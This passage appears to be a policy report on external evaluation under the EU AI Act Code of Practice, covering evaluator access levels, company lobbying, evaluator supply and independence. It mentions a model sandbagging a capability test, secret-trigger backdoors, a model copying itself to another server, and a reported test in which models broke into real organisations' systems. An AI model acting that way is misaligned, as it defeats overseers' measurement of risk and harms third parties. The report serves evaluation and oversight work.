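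## Confidentiality, security and how much access evaluators get

An independent evaluator who can only send a model questions learns less than one who can retrain it or watch its internal calculations, but this deeper access could also let an evaluator do the company more damage. In February 2025, several AI companies told the German government that such access was "a red line" for them.

### What the companies told the German government

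Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, keeps a public register where lobbyists file position papers they have sent to politicians and ministries. The papers on the Code do not name their authors, but the register records who filed them.

Microsoft's German subsidiary sent the economics ministry a paper titled *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* on 10 February 2025, according to Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). In it, Microsoft objected to giving outside evaluators sufficient time, engineering support, computing budgets and "non-restrictive" access on request. It wrote that these expectations "go far beyond" existing norms, under which companies gave selected assessors access with strict guidelines and confidentiality restrictions. Microsoft wanted the Code to recognise other kinds of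 outside assessment after release, such as external research, responsible disclosure (reporting a flaw to the company before publishing it) and bug bounties, which reward people for finding flaws.

These alternatives put few secrets at risk because most of the people involved use the publicly available product. For the same reason, these alternatives are a poor substitute for testing before release.

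In its second paper, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, Microsoft asked the drafters to make outside assessment optional and to put less emphasis on grey-box and white-box access and on specific data and computing resources. It preferred flexible cooperation, in which outsiders might contribute to tests the company runs itself. Microsoft argued that a mandate would use up limited risk-management resources without clear value. Outside advice can improve an internal test, but the company would still control how to run it and what to report.

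Google's German subsidiary filed the "red line" paper after sending it to the digital ministry on 25 February, according to Lobbyregister's *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025). *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code* is a joint statement by several model providers, who marked it confidential and did not list their names. One passage on trade secrets is almost identical to a passage in Microsoft's first paper, which suggests that the companies shared text but does not prove that Microsoft endorsed the statement.

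The companies argued that grey-box, white-box and non-restrictive access could create significant security vulnerabilities and conflict with the draft's own security rules. They wanted to limit evaluators to an API, an interface through which outside software sends requests to a model on the company's servers. They also wanted to stop assessors from publishing results, because publication could discourage companies from cooperating.

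The companies' objection overstated what the draft required. The European Commission's published text committed companies only to "working towards" grey-box and white-box access after weighing the security risks, and it used "non-restrictive" only for models already on the market. In the same paper, the companies asked the drafters to delete two measures on protecting model weights that they considered overly prescriptive and partly redundant. They may simply have preferred their own security methods, but the request weakens the argument that outside access was unacceptable because it conflicted with the draft's security rules.

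Google Germany also filed two shorter papers, both sent on 17 February. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* warned that mandatory third-party risk assessments could expose "sensitive IP" and create bottlenecks, and that six-monthly reports would keep essential staff from their core business. *AI Act Code of Practice*, a one-page paper in German for members of the Bundestag, objected to compulsory outside assessment at every step of development. The Code's second draft did not go that far, since it required outside assessment before release only for some risks. The one-page paper's trade-secret and cybersecurity objections concerned information that companies would have to publish, not information they would show to an evaluator under contract.

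### Which access raises which worry

The companies had three main worries: exposing trade secrets, letting the model or dangerous findings about it get out, and losing staff time. Each worry arises from different kinds of access.

Trade secrets can leak through documents, such as a description of how the company selects its training data, and through numbers that the model returns. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators with grey-box access may be able to work out details of a model's architecture. Suppose a model chooses each piece of text from 100,000 candidates, whose raw scores it calculates from a list of 8,000 internal numbers, and an evaluator can see every score. Of any number of sets of scores, at most 8,000 can be linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others. By collecting 10,000 sets and counting the independent ones, the evaluator learns the length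 of the internal list, which the company may have wanted to keep secret.

An evaluator that works for several AI companies might also unintentionally help one of them with an idea its staff remember from working with another.

Theft of the weights is more serious, because a thief could run the model without its safeguards and the company could not take it back. An evaluator who can only ask the model questions is unlikely to obtain the weights. The danger is greater with white-box access to activations (the values a model computes as it processes text) and gradients (which show how changing each weight would affect the result). Charnock and colleagues cite research suggesting that people could use such data to reconstruct parts of a model, or even its weights.

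The danger from misuse and stolen findings depends on more than whether access is black-box or white-box. With black-box access, evaluators can only query the model, but a malicious evaluator could still use a version without safeguards to help plan a cyberattack. Evaluators may also hold working methods for bypassing safeguards, or transcripts that discuss specific pathogens, and a hacker who stole these could do harm without the model's weights.

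Any access takes staff time, because employees have to set up accounts, answer questions and supervise the security arrangements. Long evaluations and deep access take the most time. A long evaluation can also delay the model's release, or the company may keep changing the model until the version it launches no longer resembles the one the evaluators tested.

### What the final Code requires

Appendix 3.4 of the final chapter by Samwald and colleagues lists what evaluation teams must receive, and Appendix 3.5 extends this to independent external evaluators. A signatory must provide:

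- **adequate access to the model**, including, as appropriate, its activations, gradients, raw output scores (logits), written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards;
- **information** suited to the risk and the method, including the model's specification, the system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a conversation), relevant training data, test sets and past results;
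- **enough time**, normally at least 20 business days;
- **other resources**, including computing power for long, parallel and repeated runs, adequate staffing, and engineers who can find software bugs or refusals that make the model look less capable than it is.

Microsoft therefore did not get what it wanted on time, computing power and engineering support. But the companies did get a rule under which they must consider the risk to the model's security when deciding how much deep access is adequate, and must put appropriate protections in place.

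Evaluators must protect any confidential information they receive and have appropriate internal and external security protocols. The Code also provides for background checks on contractors who might reasonably obtain access to unreleased weights or to the systems that control access to them. The duty to give evaluators access does not override these checks.

The company remains responsible for protecting the weights. The listed measures include encrypting them, keeping a register of every copy, limiting who can access them, and reviewing any software interface that has access to them. A company can use a different measure if it achieves the same objective. These security duties do not apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. For such a model, fear of theft is a weak reason to refuse deep access, though its developer may still have trade secrets to protect.

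The main uncertainty is over the words "as appropriate" in Appendix 3.4. A company could conclude from them that an evaluator needs access to the model's activations, or that a login to a chat interface is enough.

### A taxonomy of access

Charnock and colleagues published their taxonomy in January 2026 to make such disagreements more precise. They separate access to the model, information about it, and time.

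They describe access to the model in four steps:

- **None before release.** Evaluators can test only the commercial version afterwards, when safeguards and usage limits may hide what the model can do.
- **Black-box.** Evaluators send requests and read the answers. They may also get the written reasoning, a version without safety training, versions from different stages of training, and a switch that turns off the safety filters.
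- **Grey-box.** Evaluators can also fine-tune the model on their own data, change how it selects words, see the probabilities behind its answers, and observe some of its internal values and the filters' responses.
- **White-box.** Evaluators can view and change all the internal values, set their own training objective, and test the safety filters separately from the model.

The taxonomy also divides information into four subjects, with three levels of disclosure for each. "Dual-use" data can serve both peaceful and harmful purposes.

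| Subject | Minimal | Substantial | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Training data** | Topics and sources that the company excluded, and dual-use topics that it included | Share of dual-use data, and estimates of how much got past the filters | Detailed composition, methods of selecting and generating data, and controlled searches of the datasets |
| **Deployment** | System prompt, tools and permissions | Non-public tool configurations and settings for generating answers | Design of the software that lets the model act as an agent |
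| **Internal evaluations** | Statements about the tests, such as whether any results conflict | Methods, sample sizes and confidence intervals | Full reports and transcripts |
| **Safeguards** | A list of safeguards, known weaknesses and types of incident | Design and measured performance of the filters | Direct access to the filters and the data used to train refusals |

The time evaluators get ranges from none before release to more than 20 business days. In one to three weeks, they can apply existing benchmarks and prompts but usually cannot build new tests or repeat failed ones, so they are likely to find only the obvious problems.

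Deeper access can partly make up for a lack of time. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in every 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who asks 500 times has a 61% chance of never seeing it. An evaluator with access to the model's probabilities can calculate how likely that answer is without waiting for it to appear, but only for wording they have thought to check.

Information cannot fully replace access to the model either. For instance, someone may have trained the model to behave badly when it sees a secret phrase. Charnock and colleagues write that such a backdoor would be very hard to find by asking questions, even with the full training dataset and the model specification.

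#### The three Access Levels

The paper combines these elements into three Access Levels (AL). Each one includes everything in the level below.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model access** | Black-box, including written reasoning, a version without safety training and control over the filters | Fine-tuning, control over how the model selects words, output probabilities and filter responses | Activations, gradients, logits, custom training objectives and full access to the filters |
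| **Information** | Mostly minimal, but more detailed on safeguards | Tool configurations, settings for generating answers and detailed evaluation methods | Detailed training data, full internal reports and transcripts, agent software design and filter thresholds |
| **Time** | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| **Possible use** | Minor updates or models with low systemic risk | Significant jumps in capability | Still larger jumps, especially if the release decision depends on the result |
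| **Matching standard in the Code** | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative methods |

The last row is the authors' interpretation. The Code recognises all three standards as ways of doing something "appropriately", but does not assign a type of access to each. The levels also differ more clearly in depth of access than in time allowed. Charnock and colleagues say AL1 leaves evaluators too little time to design their own tests, yet give it the same 20-day minimum as AL2.

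They regard AL1 as the least a signatory can offer, partly because after release, companies must give some researchers the version with the fewest safeguards. Sharing that version earlier probably carries a similar security risk, so a company would need a good reason to withhold it from evaluators before release. It might reasonably worry more about leaks before a launch, but that is a reason to choose evaluators carefully rather than give them a weaker test.

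AL1 will often fall short of the Code for a major new model. The Code requires evaluations to draw out as much of the model's ability as the relevant misusers could. If those misusers could fine-tune the model, an evaluator who cannot do so will struggle to meet this requirement. The Code's recitals also call for at least state-of-the-art methods in many cases, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for frontier companies.

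### What evaluators were getting

The access Charnock and colleagues found in public documents was usually shallower and shorter than AL2. Evaluators generally had black-box access for days rather than weeks. Anthropic gave external evaluators about a week with Claude Sonnet 4. It gave the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a private evaluation organisation, less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

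Some evaluators got more access. OpenAI gave METR access to a model's written reasoning and told it that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the British and American government institutes several versions of their safeguards, details of how these worked, and lists of known vulnerabilities. In earlier projects, companies had also let some outsiders fine-tune models or see output probabilities.

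The authors found no closed model on which external evaluators had tried white-box methods, and no company that appeared to have allowed more than 20 business days. They used only public information, so private arrangements may have been more generous. Still, the examples answer part of the industry's objection, because companies had already provided most elements of AL2 to somebody. But no company had publicly shown that it could provide all of them together, before a launch, to every evaluator it needed.

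### How a black-box test can miss a capability

In a hypothetical example, a company plans to add strict biological safeguards if its new model solves at least 40% of a set of 200 laboratory troubleshooting tasks. An outside evaluator has black-box access to a version that does not refuse dangerous requests. The model solves 36 tasks, or 18%. With better prompts it solves 44, or 22%, and nothing in its written reasoning looks suspicious. The evaluator reports that the model is well below the 40% threshold.

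A second evaluator, which may also fine-tune the model, trains it briefly on 50 solved tasks that are not in the test. The model then solves 110 of the 200 test tasks, or 55%. Fifty examples are unlikely to teach a model that much virology. The evaluator checks this by training an older model in the same way, and the older model's score barely changes. The new model probably already had the knowledge, but ordinary prompts did not bring it out.

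The model may have misunderstood the format of the tasks, earlier training may have suppressed the ability, or the model may have recognised the test and deliberately done badly, which researchers call sandbagging. An evaluator with white-box access could look for signs of sandbagging in the model's activations. Whatever the cause, the result matters if customers can fine-tune the model or a thief might steal the weights, because either could bring out the same ability.

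Charnock and colleagues cite experiments on open-weight models in which researchers changed a model's internal values or weights and found harmful capabilities that ordinary prompts had missed. It is not clear how often this would happen with the best closed models, on which outsiders had not tried the full set of white-box methods.

### Which objections the protections answer

Charnock and colleagues propose technical, legal and physical protections, many of them already common in other industries. A company can give evaluators temporary accounts that expire automatically, limit each person's access to what they need, and record which files they open. Non-disclosure agreements and agreed rules of engagement set out what evaluators may do with the information. The most sensitive documents can stay in a review room at the company, where staff screen and escort visitors.

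#### Theft of the weights

These protections work best against theft, because evaluators can do deep tests without holding a copy of the model. Through an API, a company can offer fine-tuning, output probabilities and even some white-box tools while the weights stay on its servers. The joint industry paper treated API access as the safe alternative to grey-box and white-box access, but an API can provide some of both.

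Limiting how much data can leave the servers adds protection. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in two bytes, takes up 2 terabytes. If an interface let out no more than 1 gigabyte a day, copying the whole model through it would take 2,000 days, or more than five years.

The same limit could hamper an honest evaluator. In a model with 100 layers and about 16,000 internal values per layer, the activations for one token (roughly a short word) take up about 3 megabytes, so the evaluator could download activations for only about 300 tokens a day. It is better to run the analysis on the company's servers and send out only the results. Evaluators might still reconstruct parts of the model from what they receive, but this arrangement makes "a red line" hard to justify for grey-box access and for carefully limited white-box tests.

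#### Dangerous findings

Protecting the findings is harder. An evaluator has to know how it broke a safeguard to report it, and a non-disclosure agreement does not prevent hackers from stealing that information. The company can keep the worst transcripts on its own systems and remove details that do not affect the conclusions. But the evaluator still needs good security, and the Code does not define what security is "appropriate" for a small non-profit that holds material a hostile government might want.

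The companies' papers also did not cover the risk that a test could harm third parties. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner Irregular left a test environment for cybersecurity exercises connected to the internet, and three Anthropic models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The incidents support the industry's view that working with outsiders can create security problems, although the cause was a failure to isolate the test, not giving evaluators too much access to the models' internals. A contract should specify who must check the isolation before testing starts.

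Outside scrutiny also helped to uncover a later case. Anthropic (2026) had searched roughly 141,000 transcripts for such incidents but missed a set from other tests with internet access. It noticed the omission while assembling transcripts to share with METR, then searched the missed set and found a fourth incident.

#### Trade secrets

Contracts and access controls protect documents well, but an evaluator's staff will still remember what they learned. A company can ask the evaluator to assign different staff to a rival's model, though this is difficult if only a few of them understand the subject. More advanced tools could reduce how much evaluators learn. For example, a secure enclave is a protected computing environment where an evaluator's test can run on a company's model without either side seeing the other's secrets. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that such tools still need to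 become more efficient and easier to use at this scale.

Some risk to trade secrets will therefore remain, and a company can reasonably withhold information that an evaluator does not need. It has much less reason to refuse a whole category of access because one part is sensitive. For example, if raw output scores would reveal the model's architecture, the company can withhold them and still allow fine-tuning.

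The companies' wish to stop assessors from publishing results is a separate matter, because a total ban would protect the companies from embarrassment as well as leaks.

#### Staff time

These protections do least to address the objection about staff time, because most of them require more of it. Someone has to review the interface, manage the accounts and escort the visitors. Suppose a company needs separate evaluations for the four risks that every signatory must assess, and each lasts 20 business days. If one employee works full-time with each evaluator and an engineer helps for half the time, the company uses 120 working days of staff time, more than half of one person's working year.

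A large AI company can manage that, although the engineers who know the model best may be busy with the launch. The burden is heavier for a firm with 60 employees. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation and using common standards, so that companies and evaluators spend less time negotiating. One such standard, AEF-1, already sets minimum operating conditions for external evaluations.

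The authors also argue that the benefits of deeper access may outweigh its drawbacks, because companies often volunteer for outside assessments that the law does not require. This is weak evidence for AL2 or AL3, because these companies could choose how much access to give, and in most of the cases the authors found, they gave less.

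## Whether there are enough qualified evaluators

Companies that agree to give outside evaluators deep access must still find evaluators who can use it. Critics of the Code's rule argued that few organisations can both test a frontier model rigorously and keep information about it confidential. They said that requiring companies to hire these organisations would delay releases while companies waited for a free evaluator, or push companies to accept weak tests from whoever was available.

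Few people in the debate denied that qualified evaluators were in short supply. The drafters mentioned the shortage in their first draft, and researchers who wanted a stricter rule also described the field as young. Providers treated the shortage as a reason to keep outside testing optional, while supporters of mandatory testing thought the field would stay small without a requirement.

### The industry's account of the shortage

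The most detailed industry account is the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published on 4 August, less than four weeks after the final Code. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum, and all four signed the Code. In *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), a letter to the US standards agency, the Forum calls itself an "industry-supported non-profit" that draws on its members' expertise.

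According to the Forum, few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments of frontier models. Experts who know a dangerous field well and can draw out a model's full abilities "remain scarce". No technical standards existed for testing frontier capabilities, so assessors designed their studies differently and their results were hard to compare. Evaluators also lacked dependable income.

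The Forum's members are the providers that would have to pay for outside tests, so they have an interest in stressing the difficulties. They also know from experience how hard it is to find a good evaluator. But they are partly responsible for the shortage, because evaluators learn by testing unreleased models, and the providers decide who can test them.

The report supports the industry's position less strongly than it may appear to. It describes members' voluntary practice, excludes assessments of legal compliance, and takes no position on the EU duty. It also says outside assessments are particularly valuable for models near a dangerous level of capability.

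The severity of the shortage depends on the kind of work. The Forum describes six kinds, but the Code requires evaluators to conduct model evaluations, so reviewing documents probably does not qualify.

| Kind of work | What the outsiders do | Main difficulty | Would it probably meet the Code's rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Replication** | Run the company's tests again | Needs a near-identical model and full records of the original tests | Yes, if they work independently |
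| **Methodology review** | Check whether the tests measure what they are meant to | Needs knowledge of both testing and the risk, and misses mistakes made while running the tests | No |
| **Holistic review** | Check the reasoning from the results to the safety conclusion | Depends on the reviewer's judgement and on documents that may not match practice | No |
| **Open-ended assessment** | Test the model with their own methods | Takes a lot of time and the scarcest experts | Yes |
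| **Adversarial testing** | Try to break the safeguards | Depends on the testers' skill and creativity | Yes |
| **Supplementation** | Design specialised tests for the company's own use | Outsiders must work closely with internal teams | Only if they also run the evaluation independently |

More organisations can repeat a test than design a good one, so replication would be the easiest way to get more evaluations from a small workforce. The Forum reports that replication often reveals coding errors, biased scoring, or results that change with slight rewording of a prompt. But a company that relied only on replication would repeat any mistake in the original design. A sensible compromise would be to use replication for models that are far from dangerous and save the few experts in open-ended work for the models that worry people most.

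### What the Code means by "adequately qualified"

The number of evaluators also depends on who counts as one. Under Appendix 3.5 of the chapter that the European Commission published, an adequately qualified evaluator must:

- have significant expertise in the relevant risk, and skill and experience in evaluating models;
- have appropriate internal and external information security;
- have agreed to protect commercially confidential information, if it needs access to any.

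The evaluator must also be independent of the signatory. The Code does not require a licence, a certificate or a minimum number of staff. Under the second and third drafts, evaluators could also qualify through recognition by the AI Office, but the final text omits this option. Each signatory therefore has to judge an evaluator's skills and security for itself.

The requirement for both kinds of expertise is hard to meet. A university virology laboratory may never have tested a language model, and a software testing firm may employ no virologists. They could probably qualify by working together, since the Code does not specify how an evaluator should organise its expertise.

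Experience is harder to acquire. A new organisation needs it to win a contract, but usually needs a contract to test an unreleased model. It could first build a record by testing open models, which costs relatively little and requires no permission.

### Why one evaluator cannot cover every risk

Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, had raised a related problem in *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. He wrote that no evaluator was a "one stop shop" for every risk and that none might ever be, because mastering all the relevant subjects would amount to starting a parallel AI company and there are only so many talented people. He thought it more realistic for different experts to assess different risks.

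Brundage concluded that outside assessors should generally not recommend for or against release. For example, a biosecurity laboratory may find that a model gives novices substantial help. Whether the company should release the model also depends on its safeguards, who will get access, and other risks that the laboratory has not studied. Its staff should report how much help they found and how certain they are, but they have no special authority on those other factors.

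The second draft required companies to record any disagreement with assessors' recommendations or conclusions. Brundage worried that companies would waste time answering broad advice from people with limited information. The final Code largely avoids this problem by asking outsiders only to evaluate particular risks.

However, dividing the work by risk can leave gaps between specialists. Suppose a model could use its hacking skills to copy itself to another server. A cybersecurity evaluator might measure the hacking and a loss-of-control evaluator might measure the tendency to escape, without either testing the combination. Under the Code, the company's own staff will usually have to look for such overlaps.

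### How many evaluators the rule needs

Public figures on the supply of qualified evaluators are poor. According to the European Commission, more than 70 organisations from research, industry and government took part in the AI Office's December 2024 workshop for evaluators, but attending did not prove that an organisation could test a frontier model. In July 2026 the Office selected 20 organisations for a more specialised workshop, but it could choose them for influential work on AI governance as well as for evaluations. Neither figure counts the organisations that meet the Code's criteria.

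Demand is easier to estimate. The experts who led the drafting assumed that the rules would cover about 5 to 15 providers. If each provider releases two models a year that need outside testing for all four specified risks, there would be 10 to 30 evaluations a year for each risk. If an evaluation takes a team eight weeks, including preparation and writing up, a team can complete about six a year. The market would then need two to five teams for each risk, or 8 to 20 in total.

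These averages are not alarming, but companies often release models at about the same time to keep up with one another. If eight companies planned launches for the same two months and five teams could test for biological risk, three companies would have to wait, share a team or release without an outside test. Teams with different specialties can't easily fill in for one another, because a cybersecurity specialist, for example, isn't trained in virology.

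The exception for similar models would reduce demand, perhaps by a lot. Demand would rise if more models exceeded the compute threshold, although many of these would be unremarkable and could use the same exception.

### Whether a duty would create more evaluators

Supporters of a duty to use outside evaluators argued that it would help end the shortage. In interface's position statement, Soder and Oueslati wrote that assessment by default would create "the necessary certainty for new evaluation organisations to enter the market". For example, a new biosecurity evaluator that costs $2 million a year to run would need four contracts at $500,000 each. If outside testing is optional, a few companies could put it out of business by cancelling their plans. A duty would make its income more predictable, so the founders could hire people before the first contract arrived.

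Demand could plausibly produce more evaluators, but this would take time. A company can commission a study in a few weeks, while a virologist may need years to become good at testing models. Soder and Oueslati also wanted the AI Office to build a pool of trusted assessors through oversight and accreditation, rather than rely on demand alone.

#### The exception for missing evaluators

The exception for a failed search could weaken this effect. When a company uses the exception, no new evaluator receives the income that would have helped it get started, and the next company to search may also fail to find a qualified evaluator.

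Without an exception, though, a company would have to stop its release because of a shortage it might not be able to fix. Soder and Oueslati accepted this and proposed a similar exemption. Even a failed call may do some good if it is public, because potential evaluators learn what work is available, which most of them would not if the company quietly approached a few laboratories.

The effect of the exception for companies that cannot find a qualified evaluator depends largely on how the AI Office treats repeated use. The Code does not limit how often a company may rely on the exception, but it does require early efforts to find an evaluator, and the Office could reasonably expect those efforts to improve with experience. A company that cannot find an evaluator for its first model under the Code has a good excuse. That excuse is weaker if the company makes the same claim for its fourth model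 two years later, having never offered an evaluator a longer contract or an older model to practise on.

#### Who pays

Demand from providers would also make it harder for evaluators to stay independent. A team that completes six equally priced evaluations a year gets about 17% of its fees from each client, even if every evaluation is for a different company. To get below the 10% or 15% limit typical of financial auditing, it would need other work, or more staff and clients. A market with many small, specialised evaluators would have enough people to do the tests, but most of these evaluators would depend heavily on a few customers.

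Funding from other sources would help. Open Philanthropy, a large US grant-maker, warned that capability evaluations were "not on track for the role they are expected to play". In November 2023 it invited proposals for benchmarks that measure what AI agents can do, and testers later ran several of the benchmarks it funded on frontier models before their release. Such grants are good value because many evaluators can use the same benchmark, but people are still needed who know how to run it and interpret the results.

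The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) makes a more ambitious proposal for the United States, a central body that would accredit and fund evaluators so that they depend less on the companies whose models they test. This would address the conflict of interest more directly than the Code does. The clearinghouse's success would depend on who paid for it and whether companies had to give its evaluators access.

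### Common methods for evaluators

One of the Forum's complaints has become less persuasive since 2025. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science issued guidance for outside evaluators, the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). This network of governments, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has ten members, including the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States.

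The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) says the guidance covers how to define an evaluation's purpose, choose suitable benchmarks, make results comparable, and improve elicitation step by step. Comparability can depend on small decisions. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a task on each attempt, an evaluator who allows one attempt will record a success 20% of the time, while one who allows ten will record at least one success 89% of the time. Both results are correct, but a reader who sees only the scores might think they came from different models.

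Guidance like this helps new evaluators avoid basic mistakes and makes their work easier for companies to compare. It is most useful for benchmarks. An evaluator planning a study with human volunteers also has to decide how to recruit them and how many are enough.

### The AI Office's plan to score evaluators

The Code lets companies decide who is qualified, but the AI Office has been working on its own criteria. In March 2025, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers see EU Commission build ‘network of evaluators’* that the Commission might use this network to draw up a shortlist of "qualified" reviewers whom companies and the Commission could hire.

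The Office took a more formal step with the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), dated 12 June, which invited experts to discuss the qualifications and independence that evaluators should have when providers engage them under the Code. Applicants needed demonstrated experience of high-quality evaluations, a strong record of work on AI governance with a focus on such evaluations, or both. Applications closed on 21 June.

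Experts from 19 organisations attended the online workshop on 15 July, where the Office presented a proposal for the requirements. On 21 October, the Office published a report on the discussion. The European Commission said the Office aims to develop and communicate "(parts of) a system for scoring external evaluators", so the Office might not publish the whole system.

The scores would cover qualification, meaning the expertise and evaluation skills that the Code also requires, and independence from the provider.

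Participants broadly welcomed the proposal but raised questions and concerns, and suggested clarifying the scoring system and the criteria for financial and management independence. The Office replied at the workshop and in its written report. The report gives the Office's current views, which may change as the field develops, so an evaluator that scores well today may not satisfy the Office next year.

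#### How scoring could affect the supply

The design of such a system matters because skill cannot make up for a lack of independence. Suppose one evaluator scores 9 out of 10 for qualification and 3 for independence, while another scores 6 for both. Both average 6, but the first may depend on the company whose model it evaluates for most of its income. The Code requires evaluators to be both qualified and independent, so a separate minimum for each would fit that requirement better than an average.

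If that minimum is too low, companies can satisfy the rule with poor tests, but if it is too high, they can more easily claim that they found nobody suitable. For example, suppose five organisations can test for harmful manipulation and only one reaches the minimum. Once a company has booked that evaluator, its rivals may be able to use the exception for a failed search, and their models would then get no outside test for that risk. A strict standard could lead to less testing unless the Office raised the minimum gradually.

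A published score would make finding an evaluator quicker and help small companies that cannot judge a laboratory's security. It could also favour established organisations, which have longer records. The workshop participants had an interest in whether scores were published, since the Office chose many of them for their experience and some could expect to be scored later. Their advice was still valuable because few others knew enough to give it.

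Much of an evaluator's best work may also be confidential. In the European Commission's *Call for participants* of 27 November 2026, for a workshop on evaluators who work inside companies, the Office asked how to take work under confidentiality agreements into account and who could grade such evaluators, giving itself as one example. Anyone who tests unreleased models faces the same problem with confidentiality. One solution would be to let evaluators show confidential reports to the Office, which could score the work without publishing it.

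The July workshop did not cover the requirements for independent experts whom the Commission may appoint to evaluate models. An organisation that qualifies to work for a provider under the Code might therefore have to meet other criteria to work for the Commission.

### The AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, has also written a standard for evaluators, *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. It covers the conditions under which evaluators work, whereas the governments' guidance covers their methods. It includes rules on conflicts of interest, such as a check on evaluators' employment and a requirement to disclose ownership by a competitor.

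The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026) names three well-known evaluators, METR, SecureBio and Transluce, as early adopters of AEF-1. SecureBio specialises in biological risks and has assessed several models before release. In every model assessment, it follows principles that expand on AEF-1.

The more evaluators adopt such shared terms, the better the terms protect them from undercutting one another, because a company that dislikes AEF-1 can look for an evaluator that does not use it.

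The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman thinks AEF-1 does too little to secure independence. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that:

- the employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers;
- evaluators must disclose ownership by a competitor, but the standard does not expressly forbid a competitor to control them;
- the rules are too lenient about family, friends and colleagues;
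- a company can still influence an evaluation through the prospect of future access;
- an evaluator's donors may have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

To illustrate these gaps, Bak-Coleman invents a man who founds an AI company with his sister, gives her his shares and leaves to start an evaluation organisation. Their father has invested in the company, and his charity funds the new organisation. During an evaluation, the sister offers her brother a job at four times his salary, with as much equity as he gave up. The brother also worries that he would lose future work if he wrote a critical report.

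The example is extreme, but each conflict in it is realistic in a field where a small group of people work for, fund and evaluate the same companies. Bak-Coleman argues that the Forum's members have substantial ties to the AI industry through billionaires, their foundations and staff who move between organisations. Charitable funding therefore does not guarantee independence if the donor will profit from a favourable result.

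The Code does not clearly solve all these problems either. Its definition of independence concerns the signatory's influence, so an evaluator that belongs to a competitor could meet it, despite having a reason to make the model look bad. A job offer that an evaluator has not yet accepted is also not obviously financial dependence.

Some of these gaps would be easy to close. An evaluator can disclose job offers, family ties and donors' investments without losing any staff, and the AI Office could take them into account in its score. But a ban on recent employees of AI companies would exclude some of the few people who know how to test these models. A standard that binds only evaluators cannot prevent a company from threatening to withhold future access, because the company controls that access.

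## What providers and the AI Office have done under the rule

A company's control over access to its models matters less if it has committed to external evaluation and a regulator can enforce that commitment. Most of the leading Western AI companies have made the commitment by signing the Code, and the AI Office has had the power to check their compliance since August 2026.

### Who has signed

On 9 September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. It listed xAI separately because xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, but xAI has the same commitments on outside testing as OpenAI. The list did not include Meta or the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai.

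The number of signatories is a poor guide to how many companies need outside evaluators, because the European Commission says a company may sign the chapter voluntarily even if it has no model with systemic risk and does not plan to build one. Euronews reported in August 2025 that some 26 companies were among the first to sign. The Commission listed fewer a year later, but its list still included the large developers Euronews had named.

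Meta refused to sign because it thought the Code restricted innovation. It has therefore not promised to follow Appendix 3.5, although the AI Office can still ask how it tests its models. On 31 July 2025, two days before the duties began to apply, xAI announced that it would sign the safety chapter (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025).

Signatories meet in a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that is meant to help them apply the Code consistently. The Code doesn't define what counts as a "minor" gain in capability or an "early" search for evaluators, and the taskforce would be a sensible place to agree on both.

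### What eight companies did before release

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, compared external testing at eight companies with Appendices 3.4 and 3.5 of the Code. It used public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. For five of the companies, it found some outside testing:

| Company and model | Outside testers | Deepest access | Longest access before release | Control over publication |
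|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic**, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research | Early versions, through an API | Not given | Evaluators may publish after the company's review and possible redaction |
| **OpenAI**, GPT-5 | Nine named organisations | A version without safety training or filters | Two to three weeks | Pre-release findings need OpenAI's approval |
| **Google DeepMind**, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Organisations it did not name | Black-box, with safety filters off | Three to five weeks | Google's staff wrote the reports |
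| **xAI**, Grok 4 | Organisations it did not name | A version without safety training or filters | More than five weeks | Evaluators may publish after the company's review and possible redaction |
| **Z.ai**, GLM-4.6 | A research academy under China's industry ministry | A version without safety training or filters | Not given | Evaluators may publish without approval after release |

The institute found no mention of external testing for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Those companies may have done none, or may have done some without disclosing it.

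All four signatories in the comparison used outside evaluators, while three of the four non-signatories reported none. The Code probably explains little of this difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 came out before the duties in Article 55 began to apply, and several of the companies had worked with outside testers for years. Companies that already used outside evaluators also had less reason to avoid signing.

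#### Time and access

OpenAI's longest evaluation was shorter than the Code's usual minimum of 20 business days (four weeks), and Google's may have been shorter or longer. xAI's self-reported figure is surprising because Charnock and colleagues later found no company that appeared to have allowed more than 20 business days. xAI did not name the testers, so outsiders cannot ask them to confirm the figure.

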